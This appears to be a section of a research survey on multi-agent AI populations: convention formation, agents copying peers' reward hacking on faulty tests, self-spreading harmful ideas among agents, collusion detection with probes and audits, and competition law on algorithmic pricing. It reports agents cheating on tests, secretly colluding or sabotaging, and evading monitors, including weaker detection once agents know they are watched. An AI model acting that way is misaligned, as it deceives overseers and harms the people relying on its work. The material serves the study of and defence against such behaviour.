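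Suspension suits a population with many honest mistakes better than removal does. If the compliant agent in the example had lost two rounds instead of 12, its owner would have had much less reason to complain. A dishonest rival would still gain from those two rounds and might file another false report right afterwards. The rival should therefore lose credibility with each false report, as under EscRepVote, while the agent it accuses faces only a short suspension until someone has checked the evidence. Nobody has yet tested short suspensions together with this loss of credibility.

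## Changing the conventions of an agent population

Reports and suspensions deal with agents one at a time, after they have broken a rule. An operator could also try to change what the whole population treats as normal, so that agents behave well because the others do. The operator would need some influence over what agents see one another do, but no orders or penalties. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) studied the simplest case, a naming game.

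### The naming game

A round of the game goes as follows:

1. A program picks two agents at random from a population, usually of 24.
2. Each agent receives the rules, a list of ten letters in random order, and a record of its last five rounds, with both players' choices and the points.
3. Each picks a letter as its "name" without seeing the other's choice.
4. If the names match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
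5. The result goes into both agents' records, and the program draws another pair.

Each agent's instructions were to maximise its own points, with no mention of a wider population, and nothing rewarded agreement across the group. Every population still settled on one name. This took about 15 rounds with Llama-3, Llama-3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and longer with Llama-2, the oldest of the four models. Populations of up to 200 Llama-3 agents agreed about as fast as small ones.

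The agents converged on a shared name by keeping a name that matched their partner's and switching after a mismatch. In a version with only two names, Q and M, Llama-3.1 agents kept their name 99.4% of the time after a first-round match and switched 97.3% of the time after a first-round mismatch. Once one name becomes slightly more common by chance, its users match more often and keep it, while users of the other name mismatch more often and switch.

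### A bias that single agents did not show

If the agents had no preference, Q and M should each have won about half the runs. Single Llama-3.1 agents with no history chose M 5,079 times out of 10,000, which is consistent with no preference. Yet M won all 40 group runs. M also won all 40 runs with Llama-3, although single Llama-3 agents had chosen it slightly less than half the time. It won 36 of 40 runs with Llama-2 and 26 of 40 with Claude, but a split at least as uneven as Claude's would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

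The bias came from how agents responded to their history. After a Llama-3.1 agent had played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, it chose M next 85% of the time. When the letters were swapped throughout this history, it chose Q only 45% of the time, though an agent that treated the letters alike would have chosen Q 85% of the time. A developer that tests one agent with an empty memory can't detect this bias. Copies of one model sometimes make the same choice from the start, as Anthropic's coding agents did with their branch names, but these copies began evenly split and still settled on the same letter.

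### How many committed agents it takes

Ashery and colleagues then tested whether a few agents could overturn a settled name. They filled every agent's memory with one name and added committed agents, which always used the other. The population stayed mixed unless the number of committed agents exceeded a threshold, called the critical mass, above which everyone switched. In the table, M is the strong name, because it tended to win from a fresh start, and Q is the weak one.

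| Model | Population | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama-3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama-2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Llama-3.1 agents abandoned the convention Q without outside pressure, while Llama-2 agents gave up the convention M only when committed agents made up two thirds of the population. In experiments with people playing similar games, the critical mass was about 25%. The comparison between models is loose, because the Llama-3 populations were twice as large, their agents remembered three rounds instead of five, and the team did only three runs with them instead of ten.

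Small differences in stubbornness can produce thresholds this far apart. Suppose an ordinary agent uses the new name whenever at least k of its last five partners used it. Let c be the committed share of a large population and x the share currently using the new name. If f(x) is the chance that at least k of five random partners use the new name, the share in the next period is c + (1 − c)f(x). The new name takes over if this is greater than x at every level below 1. The smallest c that achieves this is the critical mass:

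| Partners out of five needed to persuade an agent (k) | Critical mass |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Any committed share |
| 2 | 3% |
| 3 | 17% |
| 4 | 40% |
| 5 | 80% |

An agent that wants points should copy the majority of its recent partners, which means k = 3, and Claude's 21% is close to the 17% for that rule. Real agents don't follow a fixed rule, and the same model can be easy to persuade in one direction and hard in the other. Ashery and colleagues found that agents using the strong name soon have memories that discourage further exploring, whereas agents using the weak name keep trying the alternative. An operator therefore can't apply one population's threshold to another population, or even to a different pair of conventions in the same population.

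### When the example is a forbidden shortcut

In the naming game, neither letter is better and both are allowed. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied a case in which the example agents might copy is misconduct. The work consists of 17 experiments at Harvard Business School with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it played. Agents wrote code for problems in which one visible test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade them to tailor code to the test and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. In most experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' earlier code that showed whether each entry had been accepted or rejected.

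In teams of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna agents that produced the record themselves, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This gap may partly reflect problems that made cheating easy or tempting for the whole team. Vaid removed this confound in another experiment by planting the cheats. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra and from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

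The 44% shows that many agents cheated without needing a bad example. In another experiment, single agents with no record to read cheated in 30 of 68 cases after reading a sentence that said code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Team agents with an empty record and no such sentence cheated in four of 68. The single agents seem to have taken the sentence as permission, much as the converts in DeepMind's swarm took unpunished false proofs as a sign that the rule would not be enforced.

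A separate randomised study found a much smaller effect. In Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, 420 teams of three agents worked on similar impossible tasks, and a scripted fourth member said that it had cheated, said that it had reported the problem honestly, or stayed silent. Cheating was 66.2% with the cheating peer, 62.9% with the silent one and 55.7% with the honest one. The average hides large differences between the seven models:

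| Model | Honest peer | Silent peer | Cheating peer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 45% | 78% | 98% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 73% | 78% | 90% |
| Kimi K3 | 73% | 83% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Most GPT-5.6 Sol agents had written the cheat into their code before the peer spoke, and none read its message. The peer could influence only models that were still undecided. Ozer and colleagues also gave each agent a different task, so there was no working code to copy, and the peer's cheat carried no official mark of acceptance. Both differences between the two designs would weaken the influence of a bad example. The 94% figure is a good reason to worry about shared records of approved work, but a poor estimate of how much agents influence one another in general.

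### Why harmful ideas spread less well

A shortcut that passes the test helps an agent with its task, but an agent must be persuaded to adopt an idea unrelated to that task. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, studied messages that lead an agent to adopt an idea or action and pass it on. They tried both harmless ideas, such as a devotion to whales, and harmful ones, such as the supremacy of AI over people. Their settings included a team of six coding agents and a chain in which agents met in pairs and lost their conversation memory between meetings.

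Harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones, and some models resisted them completely. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's standing instructions made the agent almost immune to them. Warned agents also often talked the other agent out of the idea. The team also built a local copy of Moltbook, where the ideas did not spread through ordinary posts, partly because unrelated posts diluted them. On the real Moltbook, the team found several attempts to spread such ideas but no sign that any were very successful.

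If an agent passes an idea on in a share p of its meetings, the idea tends to spread when each agent meets more than 1/p others. In the chain, agents that had stored the message in their standing instructions passed it on 55% of the time, so it would tend to spread if each agent met two others. Agents that had stored it in an ordinary file passed it on 17% of the time, so each would need to meet about six. An operator could therefore slow the spread by not letting agents rewrite their own standing instructions.

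Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk real but currently limited. They developed the messages mainly against two small, fast models. Anderson suggests that the result may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate ideas that would spread in a real swarm. The risk may grow as companies link more specialised agents, because a message could then reach an agent with access that outsiders lack. Once an idea has reached much of a population, the operator must reset most of those agents at once, or the rest may spread it again.

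### Planting good examples

An operator could add agents that set a good example. Ozer and colleagues tested this directly with an honest peer, which lowered cheating by about seven percentage points overall, with most of the drop coming from DeepSeek. In 60 further teams that mixed models from different companies, cheating was slightly higher with the honest peer than with the silent one (65% against 60%). Those teams were too few to show that the example backfired, but there is no evidence in them that it helped.

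The effect of an honest example seems to depend on what it shows. The honest peer told the others that it had followed the specification, left the test failing and explained this in its report, so they learned of a legitimate alternative to cheating. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents saw only that six honest teammates had failed. Their cheating rate was 14%, compared with zero when the record was empty, even though they had seen no one cheat. A planted agent that behaves well and visibly loses may teach the others that honesty leads to failure.

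Good ideas can also change as agents retell them. In the *Mind Viruses* chains, a message about the rights of AI systems sometimes kept the request to pass it on but lost its position on rights. An operator that starts a useful convention would need to check the beliefs of the tenth agent to hear it, not just the second.

### Removing bad examples

Marking a cheat as rejected does not stop all agents from copying it. When Vaid had an AI reviewer assess the code, it rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Adding a note that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. The rejected code still showed agents how to pass. *The Troy Moment* (2026) reports that agents typically check a peer's claim before relying on it, but such a check would only confirm that the cheat works.

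Deleting the code should do more, though Vaid leaves this for future research, but it wouldn't affect agents that have already read the code. In one experiment, agents started a new problem with an empty record but in the same conversation. Those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the corresponding rates were 39% and 32%. This suggests restarting the agents that saw the cheat as well as deleting it. The carry-over may depend on the cheat having been accepted, since none of 3,055 agents cheated on the next problem in large networks where no code carried a label.

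An operator can avoid much of this work by checking submissions properly before accepting them. Vaid recommends hidden tests, which would stop a cheat from earning the label that did the most damage.

### Committed agents and the temptation to cheat

Agents in the naming game have no temptation to defect, so the game is weak evidence that enough committed, well-behaved agents could return a cheating population to honesty. If a share x of partners use the new name, an agent using it earns an average of 150x − 50 points a round, and an agent using the old name earns 100 − 150x. Once more than half the population has switched, every agent does better with the new name, so the convention would hold even if the committed agents left.

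When a test is faulty, cheating passes and honest code fails, no matter how many honest agents the operator plants. Planted agents may still influence models that imitate their peers, but the operator would probably have to keep them in the population. Giving agents credit for reporting the faulty test would change the incentive, and penalizing cheating could too if the operator detects enough of it.

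Vaid's largest experiment planted committed agents on both sides in 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours. In each network, one planted agent always cheated and 64, a quarter of the network, always submitted honest code. When the honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds. When they also warned that the test was faulty, cheating was at 12% after three rounds. The experiment shows that the warnings helped, but it can't show whether the honest agents' silent example did, because no network was run without them.

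Warnings also reduced cheating in small teams if they came early. With one cheat in an unlabelled record, 61 of 80 agents cheated. After one warning in the team chat, 12 did, and after two warnings, only two did. But once the record had marked the cheat as accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning. Operators can't rely on agents to speak up unprompted, since only 60 of Ozer and colleagues' 1,260 agents posted anything in the chat. Telling teams that an auditor read the chat roughly doubled the share that posted, from 3.2% to 6.3%, and most posts pointed out the faulty test. The instructions had forbidden agents to discuss their tasks, which was meant to keep them independent but also discouraged useful warnings.

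### Changing who talks to whom

Separating agents limits what each can copy. In Vaid's networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Papadopoulos and colleagues found much less adoption when the original carrier could reach the team only through one intermediary, but they had developed their messages for teams in which all the agents could talk to each other.

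The effect of the pattern of links is less clear than the effect of their number. Cheating reached 26% in Vaid's clustered networks, where an agent's neighbours were also one another's neighbours, and 34% in networks with random links. With only 12 networks, the difference could be due to chance.

Cutting links between agents also reduces the number of warnings they receive. If a random quarter of the agents in a network post warnings that reach only their neighbours, an agent with six neighbours has an 18% chance of receiving none, and an agent with three has a 42% chance. Sending warnings to everyone and restricting the sharing of unverified work therefore makes more sense than cutting all contact.

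Where agents gain by exploiting one another, rearranging the links between them may not help. In theory, a fixed set of neighbours sustains cooperation because cooperators then benefit mainly one another, but *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents* reports otherwise.

### Attackers and the authority to steer

Anyone who can add agents can try to form a committed minority. To make up 21% of a population with 1,000 ordinary agents, an attacker would need to add about 266. That is not hard on a network that lets one person register agents in bulk, and a handful might be enough to change a weak convention. The attacker could also issue false warnings about a sound test. Ashery and colleagues mention social control as one possible misuse.

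Committed agents are fairly easy to spot, because they keep making the same choice after it fails. But an honest agent that refuses to follow a cheating majority does the same. To tell them apart, the operator needs to know who controls each agent and what that agent is promoting. Verifying owners would help for the same reason it helps a reputation system.

Whether an operator may plant agents to change a population's conventions depends partly on who owns the other agents. A firm has the authority to steer its own coding agents this way, much as it may write their instructions. On a public network, the agents belong to other people, who may have good reasons for the conventions they follow. Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, see imitation as a way to instil beneficial norms, but warn that people could also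 exploit it and that responsibility becomes harder to trace.

With a written rule, owners at least know what the operator wants and can contest it. An operator that uses planted agents can change the same behaviour without anyone else learning that it decided to. An operator of a shared network should therefore announce the convention it wants to promote, label its planted agents and keep a record of what they did. Labels might make the agents less persuasive, or more persuasive if other agents take the labels as official approval. A trial could compare labelled and unlabelled agents before anyone uses them on a network with other people's agents.

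## Detecting collusion

An operator must establish that agents colluded before it fines, suspends or restarts them. It can look for evidence in the group's results, in its members' messages, or in the models' internal activity while they write those messages. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared results with messages for 19 language models and found that agents often talk about colluding without doing it.

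### A team task with a known best result

The Colosseum audit gives a team of agents a joint task for which researchers can calculate the best possible result. In one version, each agent stands in for a software engineer and picks one work ticket or none. Agents know their own skills and free hours but not one another's, so they talk for several rounds before choosing. The team earns points for each ticket it covers, more for urgent ones, and loses points for unsuitable or duplicate assignments. In two other versions, agents schedule meetings or move patients and supplies between hospitals.

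The basic measure is regret, the gap between the best possible team score and the actual one. If F is the team's score, x* the best set of choices and x the actual set, regret is F(x*) − F(x). The researchers usually rescale it so that 0 is the best result and 1 the worst.

Regret alone can't distinguish a harmful coalition from poor work, because a team of incompetent agents also produces regret. The audit therefore calculates how much each agent could have gained by changing only its own choice. The coalition's advantage is the average possible gain for agents outside it minus the average for its members.

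Suppose two teams of six fall equally far short of the best score. In one team, every agent could have gained 2 points by choosing differently. No pair has an advantage, so the loss looks like ordinary poor work. In the other, two agents already have the best tickets open to them, while each of the other four could have gained 3 points, so that pair has an advantage of 3.

An honest pair could also come out ahead by luck, for example because its members chose first. Nakamura and colleagues therefore picked each pair at random and ran the same problems with and without a private channel between the two agents. They looked for collusion by comparing the two sets of runs.

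An auditor needs to measure both regret and coalition advantage. In the hospital version, some coalitions included the agent in charge of supplies and were told to benefit themselves covertly. Their teams' regret was 0.04–0.09, about the same as for honest teams, but the coalition usually had an advantage. Similar coalitions told to do damage even at their own expense raised regret to 0.16–0.3. Measuring advantage alone can miss these saboteurs because they hurt themselves too, and neither measure can distinguish them from agents that are bad at the job.

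### Talking about collusion without doing it

In the main test, the two agents on the private channel either received no hint that they should collude or received an instruction to maximise their joint reward. A language model rated the conversations from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 5 (collusion is central). The table compares each model's teams with teams of the same model that had only a public channel:

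| Instruction to the pair | Models whose pair gained an advantage | Models whose rating rose by at least one point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 11 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Maximise your joint reward | 15 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

If the private channel made no difference, about half the models would show some advantage by chance. At least 11 of the 19 would show one about one time in three, and at least 15 about one time in a hundred, so the result for pairs with an instruction is much more convincing.

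The averages lead to the same conclusion. Without any instruction, the private channel raised the rating of the conversations by 0.51 points (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). The pair's advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval runs from −0.52 to 1.19, so the channel may not have changed what the agents did. The abstract's claim that most models show a propensity to collude in this test is stronger than the results on actions support.

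One model, GPT-4.1 mini, gained a significant advantage (2.18, interval 0.07 to 4.30) when the researchers extended its test from 10 problems to 50. They chose it because it had stood out in the smaller test, and they rightly call the result exploratory.

Even the rise in the ratings may partly reflect something other than collusion. In one message that the paper presents as unprompted collusion, an agent tells its partner which task it is taking and suggests they avoid duplicates, which would be ordinary teamwork on the public channel. One of the three rating scales also listed secrecy as a sign of strong collusion, and a private channel is secret by design.

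Pairs that planned to favour themselves often failed to follow through, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Even when they let a colluding pair of Kimi K2 agents choose before everyone else, the pair gained little, although better choices were available. Across the 19 models, a larger rise in collusive talk was not associated with a larger advantage. An auditor that only read messages would accuse pairs that harmed nobody, and one that only looked at results would miss attempts that a more capable model might carry out successfully.

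The audit works because the researchers know the best possible result and which two agents to suspect. In a live market, people usually know neither, so the audit is better suited to comparing models before release. Most of the teams consisted of copies of one model, and all the tasks were short. The private channel gave the pair both secrecy and extra room to talk, and the researchers could not separate the two effects. They could test this by giving another pair an extra channel that everyone can read.

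### Results, messages and internal activity compared

Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested all three kinds of evidence on the same 1,000 attempts. In each attempt, a committee of three to eight agents discussed a case for four rounds and then voted for either a fair option or a worse one. One or more agents had a secret instruction to push the worse option. When there were several, these agents shared a private channel that the detectors could not read.

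The researchers also ran 1,900 committees that did not collude, and set each detector to flag 1% of these by mistake. Some of the detectors are probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Before the vote, the detectors caught these shares of the attempts:

| Evidence | Detector | Attempts caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Results | Votes for the worse option | 0% |
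| Messages | Record of what each agent argued for in public | 5% |
| Messages | Trained text classifier | 20% |
| Messages | Language model as judge (the better of two) | 25% |
| Internal activity | Probe trained by the published method | 6% |
| Internal activity | Probe also trained on agents that refused to collude | 86% |
| Internal activity | Probe trained on agents' free choices | 45% |

Results are the best evidence of harm, and an investigator can often collect them without access to messages or models. But they arrive late, and they miss failed attempts, which made up 588 of the 1,000. Flagging any vote for the worse option separated successful collusion from honest committees almost perfectly, but only because the researchers had defined success as such a vote. In a second task, where agents reviewed code, honest boards also approved some flawed changes, and the same rule caught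 only 15% of cases.

High prices are also weak evidence of collusion, because honest sellers sometimes charge them too. Tran and Yu's forced price cuts are probably the most informative price-based test so far, but a regulator can rarely force a real firm to cut its prices.

Messages can show who proposed a plan and who agreed to it, but in 57% of the attempts, no colluder publicly argued for the worse option before the vote. Agents may also hide meaning in ordinary text, and agents that collude through public prices may send no messages at all. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one environment where agents colluded without being instructed to, the transcript mentioned the coordination in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes.

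Two of Mohsin and Rahman's text detectors caught four to five times as many attempts as the record of public positions revealed, so their treatment of that record as an upper bound on what a reader of the text could find is too strong. Messages are also much better evidence when a monitor can read the private channel. In one of the Colosseum tests, a language model read that channel and reported any coalition to the whole team. This cut the average advantage of pairs told to collude from 3.8 to 0.4 over 40 problems, the best recent result for messages.

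### What the probes detect

The best results for internal activity look far stronger. Rose and colleagues trained probes on committees in which two of four agents colluded, then combined the agents' scores into a group score. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random colluding group above a random honest one, which is 0.5 for guessing. On a card game with hidden signals that was not used in training, the best way of combining the scores reached 0.99 to 1.00 on each of four models.

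In the training data for these probes, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed by recognising the instruction. To check this, Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction and refused it. A probe trained by the published method could not tell the refusers from the colluders (AUROC 0.46). The researchers also rebuilt another published detector, which looks for unusual internal states. It flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers and 76% of honest agents that coordinated in private.

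The probe that caught 86% of attempts was trained on data that included refusers, and it separated them from colluders perfectly (AUROC 1.00). But its AUROC fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instruction from the agents' text and rescored the same messages. The probe had mostly learned to recognise an instruction that the agent had not refused. It also flagged 59% of groups whose members had the instruction but neither agreed to it in private nor voted for the worse option.

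To isolate the decision, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical prompts that left the choice to them, then trained a probe to separate the agents that joined from those that refused. The probe's AUROC was still 0.73 without the instruction, so the models' internal activity seems to reflect the decision to some extent. However, the best version of the probe caught only 45% of attempts, and more training examples did not help.

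A probe that detects instructions can still be useful, for example when an outsider has slipped an instruction into an agent's input. This probe also responded when the researchers trained a collusive goal into some agents without giving them any instruction. It ranked those agents above honest ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.995), but at its usual threshold it also flagged 21–28% of the honest groups.

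*Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) describes another method, which needs no examples of collusion. A program translates each agent's activations into words the model is disposed to say, then looks for a pair of agents that share more of these words with each other than with the rest. On committee tasks, the method reached an AUROC of 0.921, compared with 0.993 for trained probes. In one model, words for misrepresentation, concealment or remorse appeared in this readout before the reply for 86% of colluders, and for 33% of the same agents under honest instructions. But here too, only the colluders had been instructed to collude, so the words may reflect the instruction rather than a decision to collude.

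All of these methods need access to the model's internals. The developer has this access, and so does anyone who runs an open model, but a marketplace operator usually can't see the internals of other people's agents.

### How many alarms are false

Suppose 1% of 10,000 groups of agents collude, and a detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of honest groups. It flags 90 of the 100 colluding groups and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones. Of the 585 groups it flags, 90, or about 15%, are colluding.

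In general, if a share p of groups collude, and the detector catches a share r of them and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, the share of alarms that are real is pr / (pr + (1 − p)f). When collusion is rare, the false-alarm rate therefore matters more than the catch rate. The table applies the formula to Mohsin and Rahman's two better probes, at two thresholds each:

| Detector | Real alarms | False alarms | Share real |
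| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Example detector, 5% false-alarm rate | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Probe trained on refusers, 1% | 86 | 99 | 46% |
| Probe trained on refusers, 0.1% | 70 | 10 | 88% |
| Probe trained on free choices, 1% | 45 | 99 | 31% |
| Probe trained on free choices, 0.1% | 24 | 10 | 71% |

A stricter threshold misses more collusion but makes each alarm much more likely to be correct. AUROC alone doesn't show this trade-off. The probe trained on free choices has an AUROC of 0.91, but at a 1% false-alarm rate more than two thirds of its alarms would be false.

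The threshold may also produce more false alarms in a new setting. When Mohsin and Rahman moved a probe from the committees to code review, a threshold meant to give 1% false alarms gave 2.5%. Moving a probe from code review to the committees gave 4%. At that rate, the example would have 396 false alarms instead of 99. The AUROC stayed above 0.96 in both directions, so it showed little sign of the problem.

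Repeated checks add further false alarms. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of honest groups each week would flag about 93% of them at least once in a year, if its errors were independent from week to week. To control this, Rose and colleagues describe a detector that starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each check by a number that averages at most 1 when nobody colludes. If the detector raises an alarm only when the score reaches 100, an honest group has at most a 1% chance of ever being flagged. The guarantee depends on knowing how honest groups behave, because otherwise nobody can confirm that the average is at most 1.

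### Competition, cooperation or collusion

Better statistics can't settle every case, because the same observation can have innocent or harmful explanations:

| Observation | Independent behaviour | Useful cooperation | Collusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two sellers charge the same price | They have equal costs and compete until both prices are close to cost | One owner runs both shops openly from one price list | Each keeps its price high because the other will match any cut |
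| Several agents use the same file | Each looks up facts in a public manual | Colleagues record bugs so that nobody repeats the work | Agents taking separate tests exchange answers |

Some of these differences are factual, such as the sellers' costs and how they respond to a price cut, while others depend on what the people in charge allowed. Rose and colleagues count a group as colluding if its members communicated, directly or by observing one another's actions, and then acted in a way the operator considers harmful. They don't require that the agents benefit, because it is unclear whether language models have consistent interests. They note that the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not obviously benefit.

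Ideally, Rose and colleagues would also require that the agents did the harm only because they communicated. They leave this requirement out of their working definition because investigators often can't rerun events without the communication to check. Without this requirement, two agents that chat about something harmless and then independently break the same rule might count as colluders.

Looking inside the models doesn't remove the ambiguity. The probe trained on free choices produced its worst false alarms on honest agents that coordinated in private. Mohsin and Rahman conclude that the probe responds more to private agreement than to hidden intent.

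An operator can make collusion easier to detect by stating in advance which agents may cooperate, on what, and through which channels. Sharing a file outside those limits would then be a breach, whatever the agents intended. However, strict limits would also forbid some harmless help, and a breach would not necessarily count as an agreement in law.

### What a detector needs besides accuracy

Copies of one model tend to act alike even without colluding, so a detector needs an explicit baseline for how similarly the agents would behave if they acted independently. An operator can measure this baseline by running the same agents on the same task with no way to communicate, and then look for similarity above it.

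A good detection method can fail if its baseline is wrong. Molinari and Bettineschi assume that honest agents all have the same role, so no honest pair has more in common than any other. They also tested their method on teams whose members had different roles, such as one developer and three reviewers. Honest pairs could then share ideas that came from their jobs, and the AUROC fell to 0.519, barely better than guessing. The method also had only one observation of each agent in these tests, which may explain part of the fall.

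Developers should also test a detector on agents, tasks and instructions not used to build it. Rose and colleagues found that probes trained on agents told to collude transferred only partly to agents that colluded without being told to. On another set of cases where agents colluded without being told to, Mohsin and Rahman's probe did no better than guessing. A simple classifier based on word counts reached an AUROC of 0.89 on those cases because the agents discussed their collusion openly. An operator that had replaced its message monitor with the probe would have missed these easy cases.

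One version of Mohsin and Rahman's detector caught 87% of attempts normally, but only 71% when the researchers told the agents that they were being monitored. Resetting the detector's threshold recovered much of the loss. An operator that publishes its monitoring rules should therefore test its detector on agents that have read them.

The tests also need many honest groups, including some whose agents refuse to collude and some whose agents coordinate for good reasons. By the rule of three, showing that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1% requires testing about 3,000 honest groups without a false alarm. Mohsin and Rahman had 3,894, so their 0.1% threshold is based on about four false alarms.

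Someone should investigate an alarm before anyone imposes a penalty. In the example with 585 alarms, automatic fines would punish 495 honest groups. A second check that is as accurate as the first and makes its errors independently would leave 81 colluding groups and about 25 honest ones, so roughly three in four of the remaining alarms would be correct. To keep the errors independent, the second check should use a different kind of evidence.

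Investigators also have to establish who did what. In groups of four, Molinari and Bettineschi's method divides the agents into two pairs. It finds the right division in 99% of the runs where it detects collusion, but it can't tell which pair colluded. One of Mohsin and Rahman's methods identified the colluders exactly, but mostly by finding the agents that had been given the instruction to collude. An agent that received such an instruction may have done nothing wrong, and the person who sent it may be the one to hold responsible.

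Where possible, investigators should rerun the agents without the suspicious channel or message and see whether the harmful behaviour disappears. This would test the causal link that Rose and colleagues had to leave out of their definition. Agents behave differently from one run to the next, so the test would need many runs both with and without the channel or message. The operator would also have to keep prompts, records and a working copy of the model.

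## Competition law and government guidance

Proof that agents colluded leads to a penalty only if some rule forbids what they did. A marketplace operator can write such a rule for its own members. Elsewhere, the main rules come from competition law, which legislators wrote for firms run by people.

### Why cartel law looks for an agreement

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Two sellers break this law if they agree on a minimum price, but not if each, without any agreement, keeps its price high because it expects the other to match any cut. The Supreme Court said in 1993 that this second practice, called tacit collusion, is "not in itself unlawful", although customers may pay the same price in both cases.

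In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, the economists Clark and Ershov (2023) give two reasons why authorities look for communication instead of high prices. First, it is hard to be certain that collusion caused a high price. Second, when people coordinate, the rule they follow, such as "match any cut at once", exists only in their heads. Remedies are a further difficulty, because a court can order competitors to stop meeting but can hardly order a seller to ignore a rival's public price.

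If real competitors had deployed Anthropic's pricing agents, the agents' private agreement on price floors would have been an ordinary cartel. But the price matching that continued without a private channel would probably have been legal, even if the price was far above cost.

### Margins at German petrol stations

The best historical evidence that software can raise prices without an agreement comes from a study of German petrol stations by Clark, Ershov and two colleagues. No public record lists which stations use pricing software, so the team inferred it from sudden changes in four measures: how often a station changed its price in a day, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how strongly it responded to oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changes occurred within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, mostly in mid-2017,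 when such software became widely available.

Stations that adopt software may differ from the rest in other ways. The team therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, on the assumption that brands help their stations pay for new technology. By this method, adoption raised margins by about 15%. The increase was much larger for stations with local competitors than for those without. In markets with two or three stations, margins were almost 40% higher if all of them had adopted than if none had.

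The often-quoted increases of 9% and 28% come from a 2020 working paper in which Assad and the same colleagues separately examined two-station markets. Margins in those markets did not change when only one station adopted the software, but rose by 28% when both did. The later version has the same pattern, and Harrington (2024) quotes its finding that margins in small markets rise only if every station adopts. A lone adopter should also have gained if the software had only helped stations understand their customers better.

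Prices also moved as one would expect under tacit collusion. Where all stations had adopted, a station became more likely to respond immediately to a competitor's price cut with a cut of its own, but no more likely to follow an increase. The study's weak point is its method of predicting adoption, which fails if brands changed their pricing strategy in another way when they introduced the software. Clark and Ershov also say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the firms.

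It remains unclear whether neighbouring stations used the same software. Harrington reports that one developer's product, from a2i Systems, was widely adopted in Germany. If rivals feed their data into one program that then recommends prices to all of them, the developer may be acting as the hub of a cartel, which existing law covers. If they use separate programs that learned to match each other, existing law probably doesn't apply. Clark and Ershov therefore want authorities to take a census of pricing software.

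They also point out that pricing software has its pricing rule written in its code, where an authority could find it and ban it. This is much less true of agents built on language models. Such an agent's tendency to match price cuts depends on its prompt and billions of learned parameters, and an inspector can't read it from these any more easily than from a person's mind. Their other suggestion, testing pricing software in simulated markets before use, still applies to these agents, because a test only needs to show how the agent reacts when a rival cuts its price.

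### The United States in late 2026

The leading American case concerns RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to competing landlords. The Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and later added large landlords to the case. Mealey's *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute* (2026) summarises the allegation that RealPage collected nonpublic information from landlords and ran it through its software to align their prices.

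RealPage settled in November 2025 without a trial and without admitting anything. The US Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) gave it 180 days to change its products:

- The software may no longer use other landlords' nonpublic data when it recommends a rent, apart from a narrow exception for properties with little data of their own.
- RealPage may train its models on such data only if it is at least 12 months old and doesn't come from current leases.
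- The software may accept its own recommendations automatically only within limits that each landlord has set.
- A limit on how far the recommended rent can move in a day must be the same for increases and decreases.
- RealPage may not reward landlords for accepting a recommendation or make it harder to reject one.

A court-appointed monitor checks compliance. The court approved the deal in May 2026, although MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) calls the approval final in its headline and preliminary in its summary. The landlord LivCor received its own final judgment by 1 July.

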